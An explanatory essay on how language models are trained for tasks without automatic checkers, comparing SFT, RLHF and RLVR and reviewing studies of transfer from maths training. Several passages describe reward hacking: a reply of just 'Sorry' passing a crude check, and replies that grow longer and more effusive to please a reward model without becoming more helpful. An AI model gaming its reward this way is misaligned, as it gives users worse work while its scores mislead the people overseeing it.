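# How AI learns tasks whose results cannot be checked: generalisation, imitation and the evidence for each

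## The question and the ways a model can be trained

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers train it in two broad stages, first on a very large body of human writing and then to answer questions, follow instructions and solve problems. In the second stage, progress has been fastest on tasks where another program can check the answer, above all in mathematics and computer code. Much of what people want from these systems has no such checker, including consoling someone, applying common sense, writing a good story and choosing which research idea to pursue. People disagree about how models improve at such tasks and how far they can improve.

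Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who helped to found OpenAI, gave a fairly pessimistic answer in *Verifiability*, a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Karpathy argued that hand-written software automates what a programmer can specify, while neural networks automate what someone can verify, because training searches for a network that scores well against some objective. The result depends on how much the network can practise. Practice needs an environment that is resettable (a new attempt can begin), efficient (the model can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process can score each attempt). School algebra meets all three conditions. Where a task does not meet them, ability has to come from "neural net magic of generalization fingers crossed, or via weaker means like imitation". He therefore expects AI to improve quickly at verifiable tasks, possibly surpassing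 the best human experts, and more slowly at creative work, strategic work and anything that combines real-world knowledge with context and common sense.

The claim is that a model can learn an unverifiable skill in two ways, by generalisation or by imitation, and that one is worse than the other. Whether this is right depends on what "unverifiable" means and on how each kind of training changes a model.

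### Why a task may have no checker

A task is verifiable if an automatic procedure can score any attempt reliably and with few resources. Tasks can be unverifiable for different reasons, which call for different remedies.

Sometimes people disagree on the answer. Two careful readers can rank the same pair of short stories in opposite orders without either making a mistake. Better checking cannot settle this because there is no correct ranking to check against, so a developer can only decide whose taste should count.

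In other cases people agree well enough about which results are good, but no program can make the same judgement. Most adults, for example, can tell a consoling message from a hurtful one. But a training run may need scores for millions of attempts, and nobody can hire enough people to read them all.

A result can also arrive too late to be useful for training. A plan for a Mars mission is tested only once, years after someone wrote it, and it may take a decade to learn whether a research direction was worthwhile. These results may be perfectly objective, but the tasks don't meet Karpathy's requirement for many quick and easy attempts.

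Finally, a question may have a clear, checkable answer, but nobody has built a large supply of similar questions. For example, a program can check the answer to a riddle about everyday life against a key, but a few hundred hand-written riddles give a model little to practise on. This is the easiest obstacle to remove, because money and effort would be enough to produce more questions.

People often ask models to do such tasks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had contractors sort the requests that customers were sending to OpenAI's early models. About 57% were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and about 18% were for classification or question answering, the types easiest to score automatically. The figures predate today's heavy use of models for programming, so the present mix is surely different.

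### One reply under four kinds of training

Suppose a friend writes that her dog died last night and that she keeps listening for it at the door. Call her message $x$ and a possible reply $y$. The reply is a string of tokens (words or fragments of words) $y_1, \dots, y_T$. A language model $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the billions of numbers that training adjusts, gives every possible reply a probability, which it builds up token by token:

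$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training on text prediction raises this quantity for passages that people wrote. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not necessarily answer it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, gives the example of a base model that is given the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with a question about the capital of Germany. Given the message about the dog, such a model might produce the friend's next sentence, or a series of comments from a pet forum, some kind and some callous, since the web contains all of these.

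Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows this down. Developers collect messages together with replies $y^*$ that people wrote as good examples, and they maximise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^*)} \left[ \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}) \right]$$

This stage uses the text-prediction objective again, on much narrower data. Lambert explains that developers leave the tokens of the message out of the sum so that the model learns to write replies and not to predict users. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts and about 40 contractors for this stage. If a contractor answered the friend with "I'm so sorry, she was lucky to have you", each training step on that reply makes "so" slightly more likely after "I'm", and likewise for each later word in the sentence. The objective doesn't measure how comforting a reply is, so a warm reply in different words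 and a reply that tells the friend to get a puppy both count only as departures from the example. In practice, the warm paraphrase usually becomes more likely too, because the network uses many of the same internal computations for related sentences, but this is a result of generalisation that the objective doesn't directly reward.

Reinforcement learning (RL) drops the example reply. The model writes its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the better ones more probable. Lambert writes the usual objective as an expected reward minus a penalty:

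$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \big[ r(x, y) \big] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score. The second term measures how far the model has drifted from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the version that entered this stage, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. In a typical update, the model writes several replies to the same message, and the algorithm subtracts their average score from each reply's score. *CurES* (2025), a paper on choosing training problems, defines this difference as the advantage, $A(x,y) = r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]$. The update makes replies that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

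SFT and RL update a model in similar ways. The lecture text *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that the RL update has the same gradient as ordinary text prediction, except that each generated response is weighted by its reward. One could describe SFT as copying a person's reply with a weight of one, and RL as copying the model's own replies with weights that depend on the score, so what RL teaches depends mostly on where the score comes from.

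In RL from human feedback (RLHF) it comes from a reward model, which is a second network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine replies to the same prompt and asked for a ranking, which yields between six and 36 pairs at a time. They then fitted a score $r_\phi$ to the pairs. The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of contests:

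$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(x,y_1)}}{e^{r_\phi(x,y_1)} + e^{r_\phi(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_1) - r_\phi(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives 2 to a reply that asks what the dog was like and 1 to a brisk reply that recommends keeping busy. The formula then predicts that people will prefer the first reply about 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between them. The scores therefore rank replies against each other but don't establish that any reply is correct. Ranking is enough for RL, which works with differences from the average.

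RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the rest of the procedure and replaces the reward model with a program. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe on which Lambert worked, introduced the name. The score, as *CurES* defines it, has only two possible values, and one can write it as

$$r(x,y) = \mathbf{1}\big[\,a(y) = a^*(x)\,\big]$$

Here $a(y)$ is the final answer that the attempt gives and $a^*(x)$ is the stored solution. The bracket equals 1 when the two match and 0 when they differ. If the prompt asks for 17 times 24, an attempt that ends in 408 earns 1 and any other earns 0. The method spread quickly. In a review of 2025 that Willison quoted that December, Karpathy described RLVR as the new major stage of training and credited it with getting models to work through problems in intermediate steps. The programmatic score is also harder to cheat than a learned one, which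 is partly why, according to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models have removed the drift penalty from the objective.

The program cannot score replies to the message about the dog, because it has no stored answer to compare them with. If it gives every reply 0, the average and every advantage are also 0, so the reward doesn't change the model, however many replies the model writes. The reward also has no effect when the model always fails or always solves a mathematics problem. Lambert reports that many teams therefore keep only the training problems that the starting model gets right between 20% and 80% of the time. A programmer could check something else about the reply, such as whether it has fewer than sixty words and includes "sorry", and *Tulu 3* does train on instructions whose fulfilment a program can test. But the single word "Sorry" would then get full marks. Raising the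 score without doing better at the task it stands for is called reward hacking, and it is more likely when a crude check is used to measure a subtle quality.

### Copying replies and copying ratings

SFT and RLHF both train models to imitate people, but they imitate different things. In SFT, the language model learns to produce what people produce. In RLHF, a reward model learns to rate replies as people do, and the language model is then trained to produce replies that get high ratings, which can include replies that no contractor wrote.

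The difference matters wherever good work is easier to recognise than to produce. Many people who would struggle to write a letter of condolence can recognise a good one. If a model writes at the contractors' level and produces an excellent letter one time in twenty, the chance of at least one excellent letter in twenty attempts is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. If a judge can spot that letter, the model can be trained towards it, whereas SFT on the contractors' own letters would reproduce their usual standard.

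Ouyang and colleagues compared their largest model after RLHF with a model of the same size after SFT alone, and judges preferred the RLHF model in about 73% of head-to-head judgements. Most of the judges were contractors whose preferences had shaped the reward, which favours the RLHF model, but contractors who had supplied no training data ranked the models in much the same way. The comparison measures what people prefer when they read a reply, which is close to the goal for a message of comfort but further from it for a research plan.

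The reward model appears to predict a contractor's choices almost as well as another contractor would. Training contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues split them into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for people in the groups they were trained on. They were still wrong about three pairs in ten, and RL pursues high scores even when the responses are no better. Lambert calls the reward at best a proxy and names a bias towards length as one known result. A reply to the friend could keep getting longer and more effusive, and keep scoring better, well after it had stopped becoming more comforting. The drift penalty is meant to stop the search before that happens.

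This method doesn't fit clearly into Karpathy's dichotomy. Read literally, his third condition requires only an automated process that can reward any attempt, and a reward model is such a process. His examples of verifiable tasks include the time people spend watching videos, which is a measure of human reactions. A reward model is less reliable than a checker, but the difference is one of degree. Developers have since built similar substitutes for a checker, including rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for an AI judge to apply.

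### Whether an imitator can outdo the people it imitates

The case for calling imitation weak rests on a simple argument: a perfect copy of a group of people performs as that group performs, and no better than its best member. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a version of it. Let $k$ experts $f_1, \dots, f_k$ answer the same questions, each equally often, and let $R$ be the average quality of someone's answers. A model $\hat f$ that imitates this data perfectly, with no limit on the amount of data, reproduces the mixture of the experts. Its quality is then the average of theirs:

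$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i)$$

The proof assumes that the model gives answers at random, in the same proportions as in the data. But developers can lower the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most likely answer. Near zero, the model gives the most common answer every time, which amounts to a majority vote.

A majority vote can be more accurate than a single judge. If three judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability $0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$. With eleven such judges, the probability is about 92%. If the judges all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one judge picked at random.

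Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained small models on human games from a Lichess collection of about a billion, using only games by players rated below a chosen cut-off. The models received the moves and the result as text, without the board or the rules. At near-zero temperature, the models with cut-offs of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their data. The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions, which fits the idea that weak players blunder at different moments and voting removes the blunders. The model with a cut-off of 1500 did not surpass its data. Zhang and colleagues suspect that stronger players make more similar mistakes, and they did find less variety in the higher-rated group's moves. They interpret the overall result as errors averaging out, and say it gives no evidence that the model found ideas beyond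 a human expert.

The condition that writers make independent errors is hard to meet. Many people respond to grief with some variant of "at least she had a long life". Where most people give that reply and it is unhelpful, a vote among imitated writers produces it more reliably than any single writer would. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines shared misconceptions of this kind. It describes experiments in which simulated experts had partial knowledge of a web of invented facts and language models were trained on what they wrote. With 100 experts who each knew only a fifth of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the experts' right answers agreed while their wrong answers varied. The model also came close to perfect accuracy when experts wrote mainly about what they knew,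 even if each knew only 10% or 1% of the facts. This second mechanism offers more hope of a helpful reply to the friend whose dog died, provided that people who understand bereavement write about it more than others do.

In a third experiment, Abreu and colleagues asked a model for facts that no expert knew but that followed from combining what two of them knew. Success was much more modest, at 34% against 20% for the better of two shortcut guesses, but it rose above 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step. So in principle a model can surpass the sources it imitates by cancelling their errors, relying on the right source and, to some extent, combining their knowledge. But both the ceiling and the ways around it depend on a measure of quality $R$. Where readers differ about a story, it is not clear what surpassing them would mean.

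### Amodei's case for breadth

The last of those experiments also blurs Karpathy's distinction between imitation and generalisation. Text prediction is imitation on the largest scale anyone has tried, and it generalises. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, based his own view on this generalisation in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, learned from a narrow range of mostly literary text and performed poorly on other kinds, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web. Amodei recalled giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, a rough linear regression that had not appeared in its training data in that form.

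Amodei expects RL to repeat this history. Developers began with mathematics competitions, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks. He says the purpose is to reach generalisation, not to teach every skill one by one. Patel objected that so much emphasis on verification suggests a lack of faith in generalisation, since people become good at both verifiable and unverifiable tasks. Amodei answered, "We already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't." He put the chance of what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center within ten years at 90%. Some of his remaining doubt concerned wars and corporate turmoil. The rest concerned tasks that nobody can easily verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery on the scale of the gene-editing method CRISPR, and writing a novel. He was "almost certain" of a reliable path to these as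 well. If he is wrong, he said, models will do all the verifiable tasks and many of the skills will carry over, but not all the way. The philosopher Toby Ord leans towards that outcome and expects performance on unverifiable tasks to level off lower.

Amodei offered no measurements for the transfer he reported, and he leads a company that profits if people believe in it. His analogy with GPT-2 is also imperfect. The web text behind GPT-2 already contained letters of condolence, novels and advice, so broader data exposed the model directly to writing that can't be checked. Adding more checkable tasks to RL gives a model no direct training on uncheckable ones. Amodei does count the subjective rewards of RLHF as part of the same scaling, which makes the analogy closer, but it also means that we could not tell how much of a general improvement in his models came from the checkable tasks.

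## Training on checkable problems and testing on other subjects

Since 2025, several research groups have trained models on mathematics alone and then tested them in other subjects, which is one way to test Amodei's claim. Most of the groups found that training on mathematics also helps with programming, but their results conflict on many other subjects. Nearly all of the tests have answer keys, so they measure transfer to other subjects more directly than transfer to tasks whose results cannot be checked.

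### A survey of published models

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 published models that score well in mathematics, and compared each with the model it was built from. They used three groups of tests. The first was mathematics, and the second, "other reasoning", covered programming, graduate-level science, planning and healthcare examinations. The third, "non-reasoning", consisted of CoQA (answering a series of questions about a passage), MC-TACO (common sense about time, such as how long an activity usually takes), IFEval (following instructions in ways a program can check) and HaluEval (telling facts from invented ones).

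To compare the models, they defined a Transferability Index. For each group of tests $g$, they average the model's relative gains over its starting point, and then divide by the same average for mathematics:

$$\Delta R_g = \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i=1}^{n_g} \left( \frac{s'_i}{s_i} - 1 \right), \qquad \mathrm{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of tests in the group, and $s_i$ and $s'_i$ are the scores on test $i$ before and after training. An index of 50 means the relative improvement was half as large as in mathematics. If a model got better at mathematics and worse on the other tests, its index is negative.

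The training method predicted transfer better than the model's size or family did. On the non-reasoning tests, all nine SFT models that Huan and colleagues list had a negative index, between −3 and −166. Five of the six RL models had a positive index, between 11 and 105, and the sixth, DAPO-Qwen-32B, had an index of −7.

The comparison is not quite fair because the models had different starting points. All six RL models began as base models, while seven of the nine SFT models began as versions already tuned to follow instructions. A base model often fails a test because it doesn't answer in the expected form, so almost any further training may help it. An instruction-tuned model has already had that improvement, so its score has further to fall.

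### The same problems taught by RL and by SFT

To remove such differences, Huan and colleagues took one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained copies of it on the same 47,000 maths problems. One copy learned by RL. It made 16 attempts at each problem and was rewarded for those with the correct final answer. Two other copies learned by SFT on solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. One was trained on solutions written in the larger model's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and the other on solutions written with that mode switched off. In both cases, Huan and colleagues kept only the solutions that ended in the correct answer.

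In mathematics, the average over four tests rose from 27.7 to 53.8 with RL, only slightly higher than the 49.8 reached with SFT on the long solutions. SFT on the short solutions raised it only to 32.3. On the other reasoning tests, the base model averaged 30.2 and both SFT copies averaged about 45. The RL copy's four scores average 51.0, although the published table gives 60.0, apparently by mistake. In programming, RL raised the score from 29.7 to 40.6, while both SFT copies fell below 24.

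The differences were much larger on the non-reasoning tests:

| Test | Base model | RL | SFT, long solutions | SFT, short solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Average | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 | 29.0 |

On these figures, a model that practised nothing but mathematics improved at conversation, common sense and spotting falsehoods, while its SFT counterparts lost about half or a third of their average score. But the averages need some unpacking, and it helps to work out the RL model's index by hand. Its mathematics scores rose from 13.0 to 55.7 and from 9.3 to 38.0 on two years of AIME, an American school competition, from 60.4 to 87.8 on MATH500, and from 27.9 to 33.8 on OlympiadBench. The mean relative gain is therefore

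$$\Delta R_{\text{math}} = \frac{3.285 + 3.086 + 0.454 + 0.211}{4} = 1.759$$

For the four non-reasoning tests, in the order of the table, it is

$$\Delta R_{\text{non}} = \frac{1.820 + 0.093 + 0.012 + 0.140}{4} = 0.516$$

and the index is $100 \times 0.516 / 1.759$, or about 29%. CoQA supplies 1.820 of the 2.065 in the numerator, which is nearly nine tenths of the gain. Without CoQA, the mean relative gain is 0.082 and the index is about 5%.

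CoQA counts for so much because the formula divides each gain by the starting score, and the base model scored only 10.0 on it. Scores on the other three tests rose by an average of four percentage points, a real but modest improvement. Dividing by the gain in mathematics also distorts the index. The copy trained on short solutions kept more of its ability on the non-reasoning tests than the copy trained on long ones, but its index is worse (−250 against −41) because it learned so little mathematics.

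Some of the scores are also too low to be measures of knowledge. HaluEval requires a yes-or-no verdict, so even random guessing should score about 50%, far above 2.3%. The SFT copies most likely did not give their verdicts in the form the scoring program expected, perhaps because they had learned to reason at length first. CoQA's answers are in a passage given to the model, so a base score of 10.0 probably has a similar cause. RL on mathematics rewards a model for finishing with a clear answer, and this habit could raise its scores on many tests without improving its understanding of their subjects.

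A habit of this kind is useful, because a model's knowledge doesn't help the user if the model never gets to the point. But it would do little for the tasks that Karpathy had in mind. The gain on MC-TACO, from 67.7 to 74.0, is the most relevant to those tasks because MC-TACO tests common sense. Even there, a program can look up the correct answer, as it can for CoQA and HaluEval, and the instructions in IFEval were chosen because a program can check them. A model could therefore improve on all four tests and still write a thoughtless reply to the friend whose dog died.

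### Why copying another model disturbs other abilities

Huan and colleagues attribute the difference between RL and SFT to drift. RL trains the model on its own replies, so it mostly strengthens or weakens existing tendencies. SFT on another model's solutions also teaches habits of phrasing that don't affect whether the answer is right. The model uses the same network to write all its text, so these habits can also appear outside mathematics.

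Huan and colleagues compared the word probabilities of the trained copies with those of the base model, using the divergence measure found in the RL drift penalty. On the IFEval instructions, the divergence was 0.019 for the RL copy and 0.283 for the SFT copy trained on short solutions. The RL copy stayed close to the base model even though its training had no drift penalty. They also checked how highly the base model would have ranked each word that a trained copy chose. The average rank had moved by about one place after RL and by more than ten after SFT on short solutions. When the task was to write a resignation email, 14 tokens in the RL copy's answer had changed rank, compared with 158 for an SFT copy, which had started to write "Hmm" and to repeat "Wait" many times.

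They also looked for drift inside the networks. Each layer of a network represents the text as a long list of numbers. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which such lists vary most, to measure how far the average representation moved during training. In mathematics, the shift was 8.5 for the RL copy and about 20 for the SFT copies. On the non-reasoning tests, it was 36.9 for RL, 38.2 for SFT on long solutions and 113.7 for SFT on short ones.

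The last set of figures fits the explanation badly. The copy trained on long solutions drifted only slightly further than the RL copy, yet its average score was 32 points lower. The copy trained on short solutions drifted three times as far and scored better. Drift in the outputs is a more convincing cause, especially as a sudden increase in the use of "Wait" would explain why a scoring program couldn't find an answer.

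The two training methods also differed in other ways besides whose text the model learned from. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was 50 times as high in SFT as in RL. Lower rates are usual in RL, but larger updates can by themselves change a network more. The RL copy also trained on far more material, about 1.1 million attempts in total, from 140 updates that each used 16 attempts at each of 512 problems. The SFT copies had one solution per problem and went through the collection one and a half times, so each saw at most about 70,000 solutions, counting repeats.

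Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, examined whether the amount and source of the training material matter. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller base model, on maths problems and tested it on twelve non-maths benchmarks. RL raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT did worse when it had one correct solution per problem, as in the experiment by Huan and colleagues. But it did less badly when the solutions came from a copy of the same model already trained with RL than when they came from a stronger model, Qwen3-14B.

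Hou and colleagues then gave SFT as many solutions as RL had used. With 39,000 correct solutions, SFT came close to RL outside mathematics. After they added 98,000 attempts that ended in wrong answers, SFT matched RL, possibly because a failed attempt can still contain good steps. SFT on a mixture of 90% solutions from the RL-trained copy and 10% from the stronger model did better than RL. Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of scale to variety. They had another model label the methods used in the solutions and found 138 different methods, with larger collections covering more of the rare ones.

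Hou and colleagues' results probably contain the same distortion from answer formats. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the model trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1%, where random guessing would give about 10%. The successful SFT models also depended on RL, because most of their training solutions came from a model that RL had already improved. Hou and colleagues have therefore shown that a model can acquire the benefits by copying text, but not that SFT alone could have produced them.

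Huan and colleagues have since moved towards a similar view. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* gives the main cause of transfer as on-policy training, meaning training on text that the model itself produced, and says the signal may come from either RL or supervised learning. This does not fit Karpathy's distinction, because a model trained to copy a selection of its own best attempts has an imitation objective but seems to keep its other abilities about as well as a model trained by RL.

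Two other papers suggest that the failure of SFT is less general. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that training on solutions by Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3, a Google model, than in a smaller Qwen3 model, which presumably writes more like Qwen3-32B. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that performance in other subjects first falls during SFT, then recovers and improves if training continues. Its short training runs reproduced the poor transfer, so Huan and colleagues may have measured their SFT copies when performance was near its lowest.

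In all of these experiments, SFT copies solutions that a language model wrote, so none of them tests imitation of people. If unfamiliar text causes the damage, human solutions might cause more, since people write less like the model being trained than another model does. But human writing could also contain knowledge and judgement that the model lacks, and solutions to maths problems are a poor source of either. The results are therefore evidence against a common and inexpensive way of teaching models mathematics, but they are little evidence about what a model could learn from good human writing of other kinds, such as letters of condolence.

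### Structured and unstructured subjects

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion about RL in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared 18 published RL models with the same models before RL, using 16 tests in mathematics, programming and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", which covers medicine, law, finance and checking statements against tables. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the areas a model had been trained on and fell by 3.19 points in other areas.

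Individual models varied widely around those averages. One coding model, Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-7B, gained 30 points in the area it was trained on and lost 23 outside it. The 14-billion-parameter version improved in both, by about 25 points in its own area and 24 outside it. Eight of the 18 models got worse in the areas they were trained on, and without these two coding models the average change there would be slightly negative. Declines were more common outside the trained areas, where 12 of the 18 models lost accuracy, two of them by less than half a point.

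Published models differ in their data, training algorithms and starting points, so Hu and colleagues also ran an experiment. They took DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason by SFT on a larger model's output, and trained three copies by RL on 40,000 problems each. The problems were in mathematics for one copy, programming for another and knowledge-intensive questions from many subjects for the third. No copy showed a statistically significant gain on the combined results of all the tests outside its own area, and the mathematics and programming copies got significantly worse.

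The effect depended strongly on which subject a model had practised. Hu and colleagues call mathematics and programming structured because their solutions follow definite logical steps in an exact notation. They call medicine, law and finance unstructured because reasoning in these subjects has no fixed sequence of steps and requires background knowledge, interpretation and an ability to work with incomplete information. A lawyer, for example, may have to weigh two conflicting passages of a contract without a formal rule for doing so.

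Skills carried over well between the structured subjects. In the survey, models trained only on mathematics improved by 2.2 points in mathematics and 4.8 in programming, and models trained only on programming improved by 9.5 points in programming and 15.4 in mathematics. In the experiment, skills transferred better from mathematics to programming than the reverse. But training on structured subjects did not improve results in the unstructured ones. Across the survey, the average score of models trained this way fell by 0.27 points in unstructured subjects, but rose by 11.1 in mathematics and 5.8 in programming. In the experiment, the copies trained on mathematics and on programming both did worse on knowledge-intensive questions than before.

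Transfer looked better in the reverse direction. The copy trained on knowledge-intensive questions improved significantly in mathematics and held steady in programming. Hu and colleagues suggest that unstructured reasoning contains the components of structured reasoning plus others, so practising it also exercises structured reasoning. On this view, developers who train mainly on mathematics have chosen the subject that helps least with other subjects.

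The same copy got significantly worse at knowledge-intensive questions, which were what it had practised. It is therefore hard to believe that training gave the model a broad skill that includes mathematics, since it appears to have damaged the rest of that skill. A simpler explanation is that the tests require different things. A medical question often depends on a fact, and RL can only reward attempts that the model makes. If a model with 1.5 billion parameters never learned which drug causes a certain side effect, none of its attempts will give the right reason, however carefully it thinks. Mathematics depends more on procedure, which a model can improve by practising on almost any subject. The data are not enough to decide between the two explanations.

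Answer formats may have distorted these results as well. Hu and colleagues cite Fino1-8B, a model trained on finance, as an example of poor transfer between unstructured subjects, because its score on the medical test PubMedQA fell from 3.26% to 1.28%. The answers on that test are yes, no or maybe, so random guessing would score about a third. The starting model, at 3%, was evidently failing to give recognisable answers, so the further decline is almost no evidence of how training on finance affects performance in medicine.

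Every question in these tests has a stored answer, even in unstructured subjects such as law and medicine, so the tests do not cover tasks whose results cannot be checked. If skills learned in mathematics do not carry over to a multiple-choice medical exam, it is reasonable to expect that they are even less likely to carry over to a task such as comforting a patient. This is not certain, because the model may do poorly on the exam for lack of medical facts, and comforting someone requires few facts.

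### Whether learned thinking helps with open questions

In *RLVR Training of LLMs Does Not Improve Thinking Ability for General QA*, Li, Pang and Yu (2026) came closer to testing tasks without an answer key. Models trained by RLVR usually write out a chain of thought before replying, and people often assume that better thinking will improve replies of every kind. Li, Pang and Yu devised a method called cross-generation to separate the thinking from the reply. One model writes the thinking, and another receives it as if it were its own and writes only the final answer. If the quality of the answer depends mainly on the thinking, a weak model given a strong model's thinking should answer almost as well as the strong model.

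The experiment used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the smallest model answered 67.0% correctly with its own thinking and 82.5% when given the largest model's thinking. Nearly all of the largest model's advantage came from its thinking, since letting it write the answer too raised accuracy by only one more point, to 83.5%.

The test for general questions was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an AI judge compares a model's replies with those of an earlier GPT-4 model. The smallest model's replies won 46.0% of comparisons when it used its own thinking and 56.6% when it used the largest model's. When the largest model also wrote the replies, they won 67.7%. Better thinking therefore accounted for about half the difference, compared with almost all of it in mathematics, and the rest came from how the model wrote its reply.

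Li and colleagues call this disparity discouraging, but a gain of nearly 11 points from better thinking alone seems rather encouraging for anyone who hopes that thinking is useful outside mathematics. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR, because the three models differ in size, and therefore in knowledge, and in much else. Li and colleagues did not compare one model's thinking before and after RLVR on general questions, so the experiment does not fully support the claim in the paper's title.

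Their next experiment did compare a model before and after training, but the training was on general questions, with a reward model scoring the replies as in RLHF. They then combined the untrained model's thinking with the trained model's answering, and the reverse. For Qwen3-1.7B trained on ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists, training raised the average score from 0.1842 to 0.2182. The new thinking with the old answering reached only 0.1849, while the old thinking with the new answering reached 0.2148. Training had taught the model to write replies that scored higher, but had hardly improved its thinking. Li and colleagues call this thinking stagnation. It was nearly complete in all four of their tests with Qwen3 models, but less complete in two other models, whose new thinking raised the score by 7% and 11%.

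Li and colleagues attribute this to a difference in what the reward requires. In mathematics a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so a model can increase its reward only by thinking better. On general questions, a model can increase its reward with a more pleasing style or a fuller answer without changing its thinking, and RL reinforces these easier changes. The results on MATH support this explanation only in part. After RLVR on MATH, the new thinking alone raised accuracy by 7.6 points, the new answering alone by 7.45, and the two together by 9.2. As the explanation predicts, thinking clearly improved in mathematics and barely improved on general questions. But contrary to what Li and colleagues say, thinking was not the main source of the gain in mathematics.

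Their remedy is to block the easier path for a while. The method, START, has two stages. In the first, the model writes its thinking and its answer, and the reward model scores the answer as usual, but the update applies only to the thinking. If $s_i$ is the $i$-th token of the whole text and $A$ the advantage, the update follows

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i M_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_{<i}) \, A\Big], \qquad M_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for a thinking token} \\ 0 & \text{for an answer token} \end{cases}$$

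Suppose the model thinks about two ways to answer the friend, decides to ask about the dog and writes a good reply. The update makes those thoughts more likely but doesn't directly reinforce the wording of the reply. In the second stage, ordinary RL trains the thinking and the reply together. Li and colleagues report that START produced better thinking and final answers than ordinary RL on several sets of general questions and with more than one RL algorithm.

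The answering is not strictly fixed during START's first stage, although it is described that way. The same network writes the thinking and the answer, so an update aimed at one can change the other. The experiments also used a model of only 1.7 billion parameters. They relied on a reward model, so some of the improvement may be in learning what that model scores highly rather than in giving better answers.

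*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) gives a more optimistic account of training directly on open requests. It also reports that models trained to think only in verifiable subjects don't carry the skill over well to ordinary conversation, and that openly available models trained by RLVR on mathematics lagged behind standard instruction-tuned ones. But when its researchers trained models to think at length before answering a wide range of everyday requests, and scored the answers with a reward model, the models beat those trained with standard RLHF by three to seven points on conversation tests and by one to three points on other tasks, including creative writing. Thinking can therefore help with such tasks, but in these experiments it helped most when the model had practised thinking about them.

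### Why the studies disagree

Model size is one possible explanation. Hu and colleagues used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, while Huan and colleagues used one with 14 billion. Some evidence suggests that small models get less from RL. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) uses formal questions about cause and effect. In models with at least 7 billion parameters, RLVR transferred to other kinds of question better than SFT did. Models with 3 billion parameters couldn't reason through the questions before or after training. This is to be expected, because RL needs some successful attempts to reinforce.

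But the relationship doesn't hold steadily as models grow. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how training data shape a model's answers, found that RLVR's advantage over SFT in reasoning shrank considerably at 32 billion parameters. When Hu and colleagues compared models of different sizes in the same family, the larger ones gained more in their trained areas without a matching gain elsewhere. In the survey by Huan and colleagues, a model with 1.5 billion parameters has the best index on non-reasoning tests, and the only RL model with a negative index has 32 billion, so size cannot be the main explanation.

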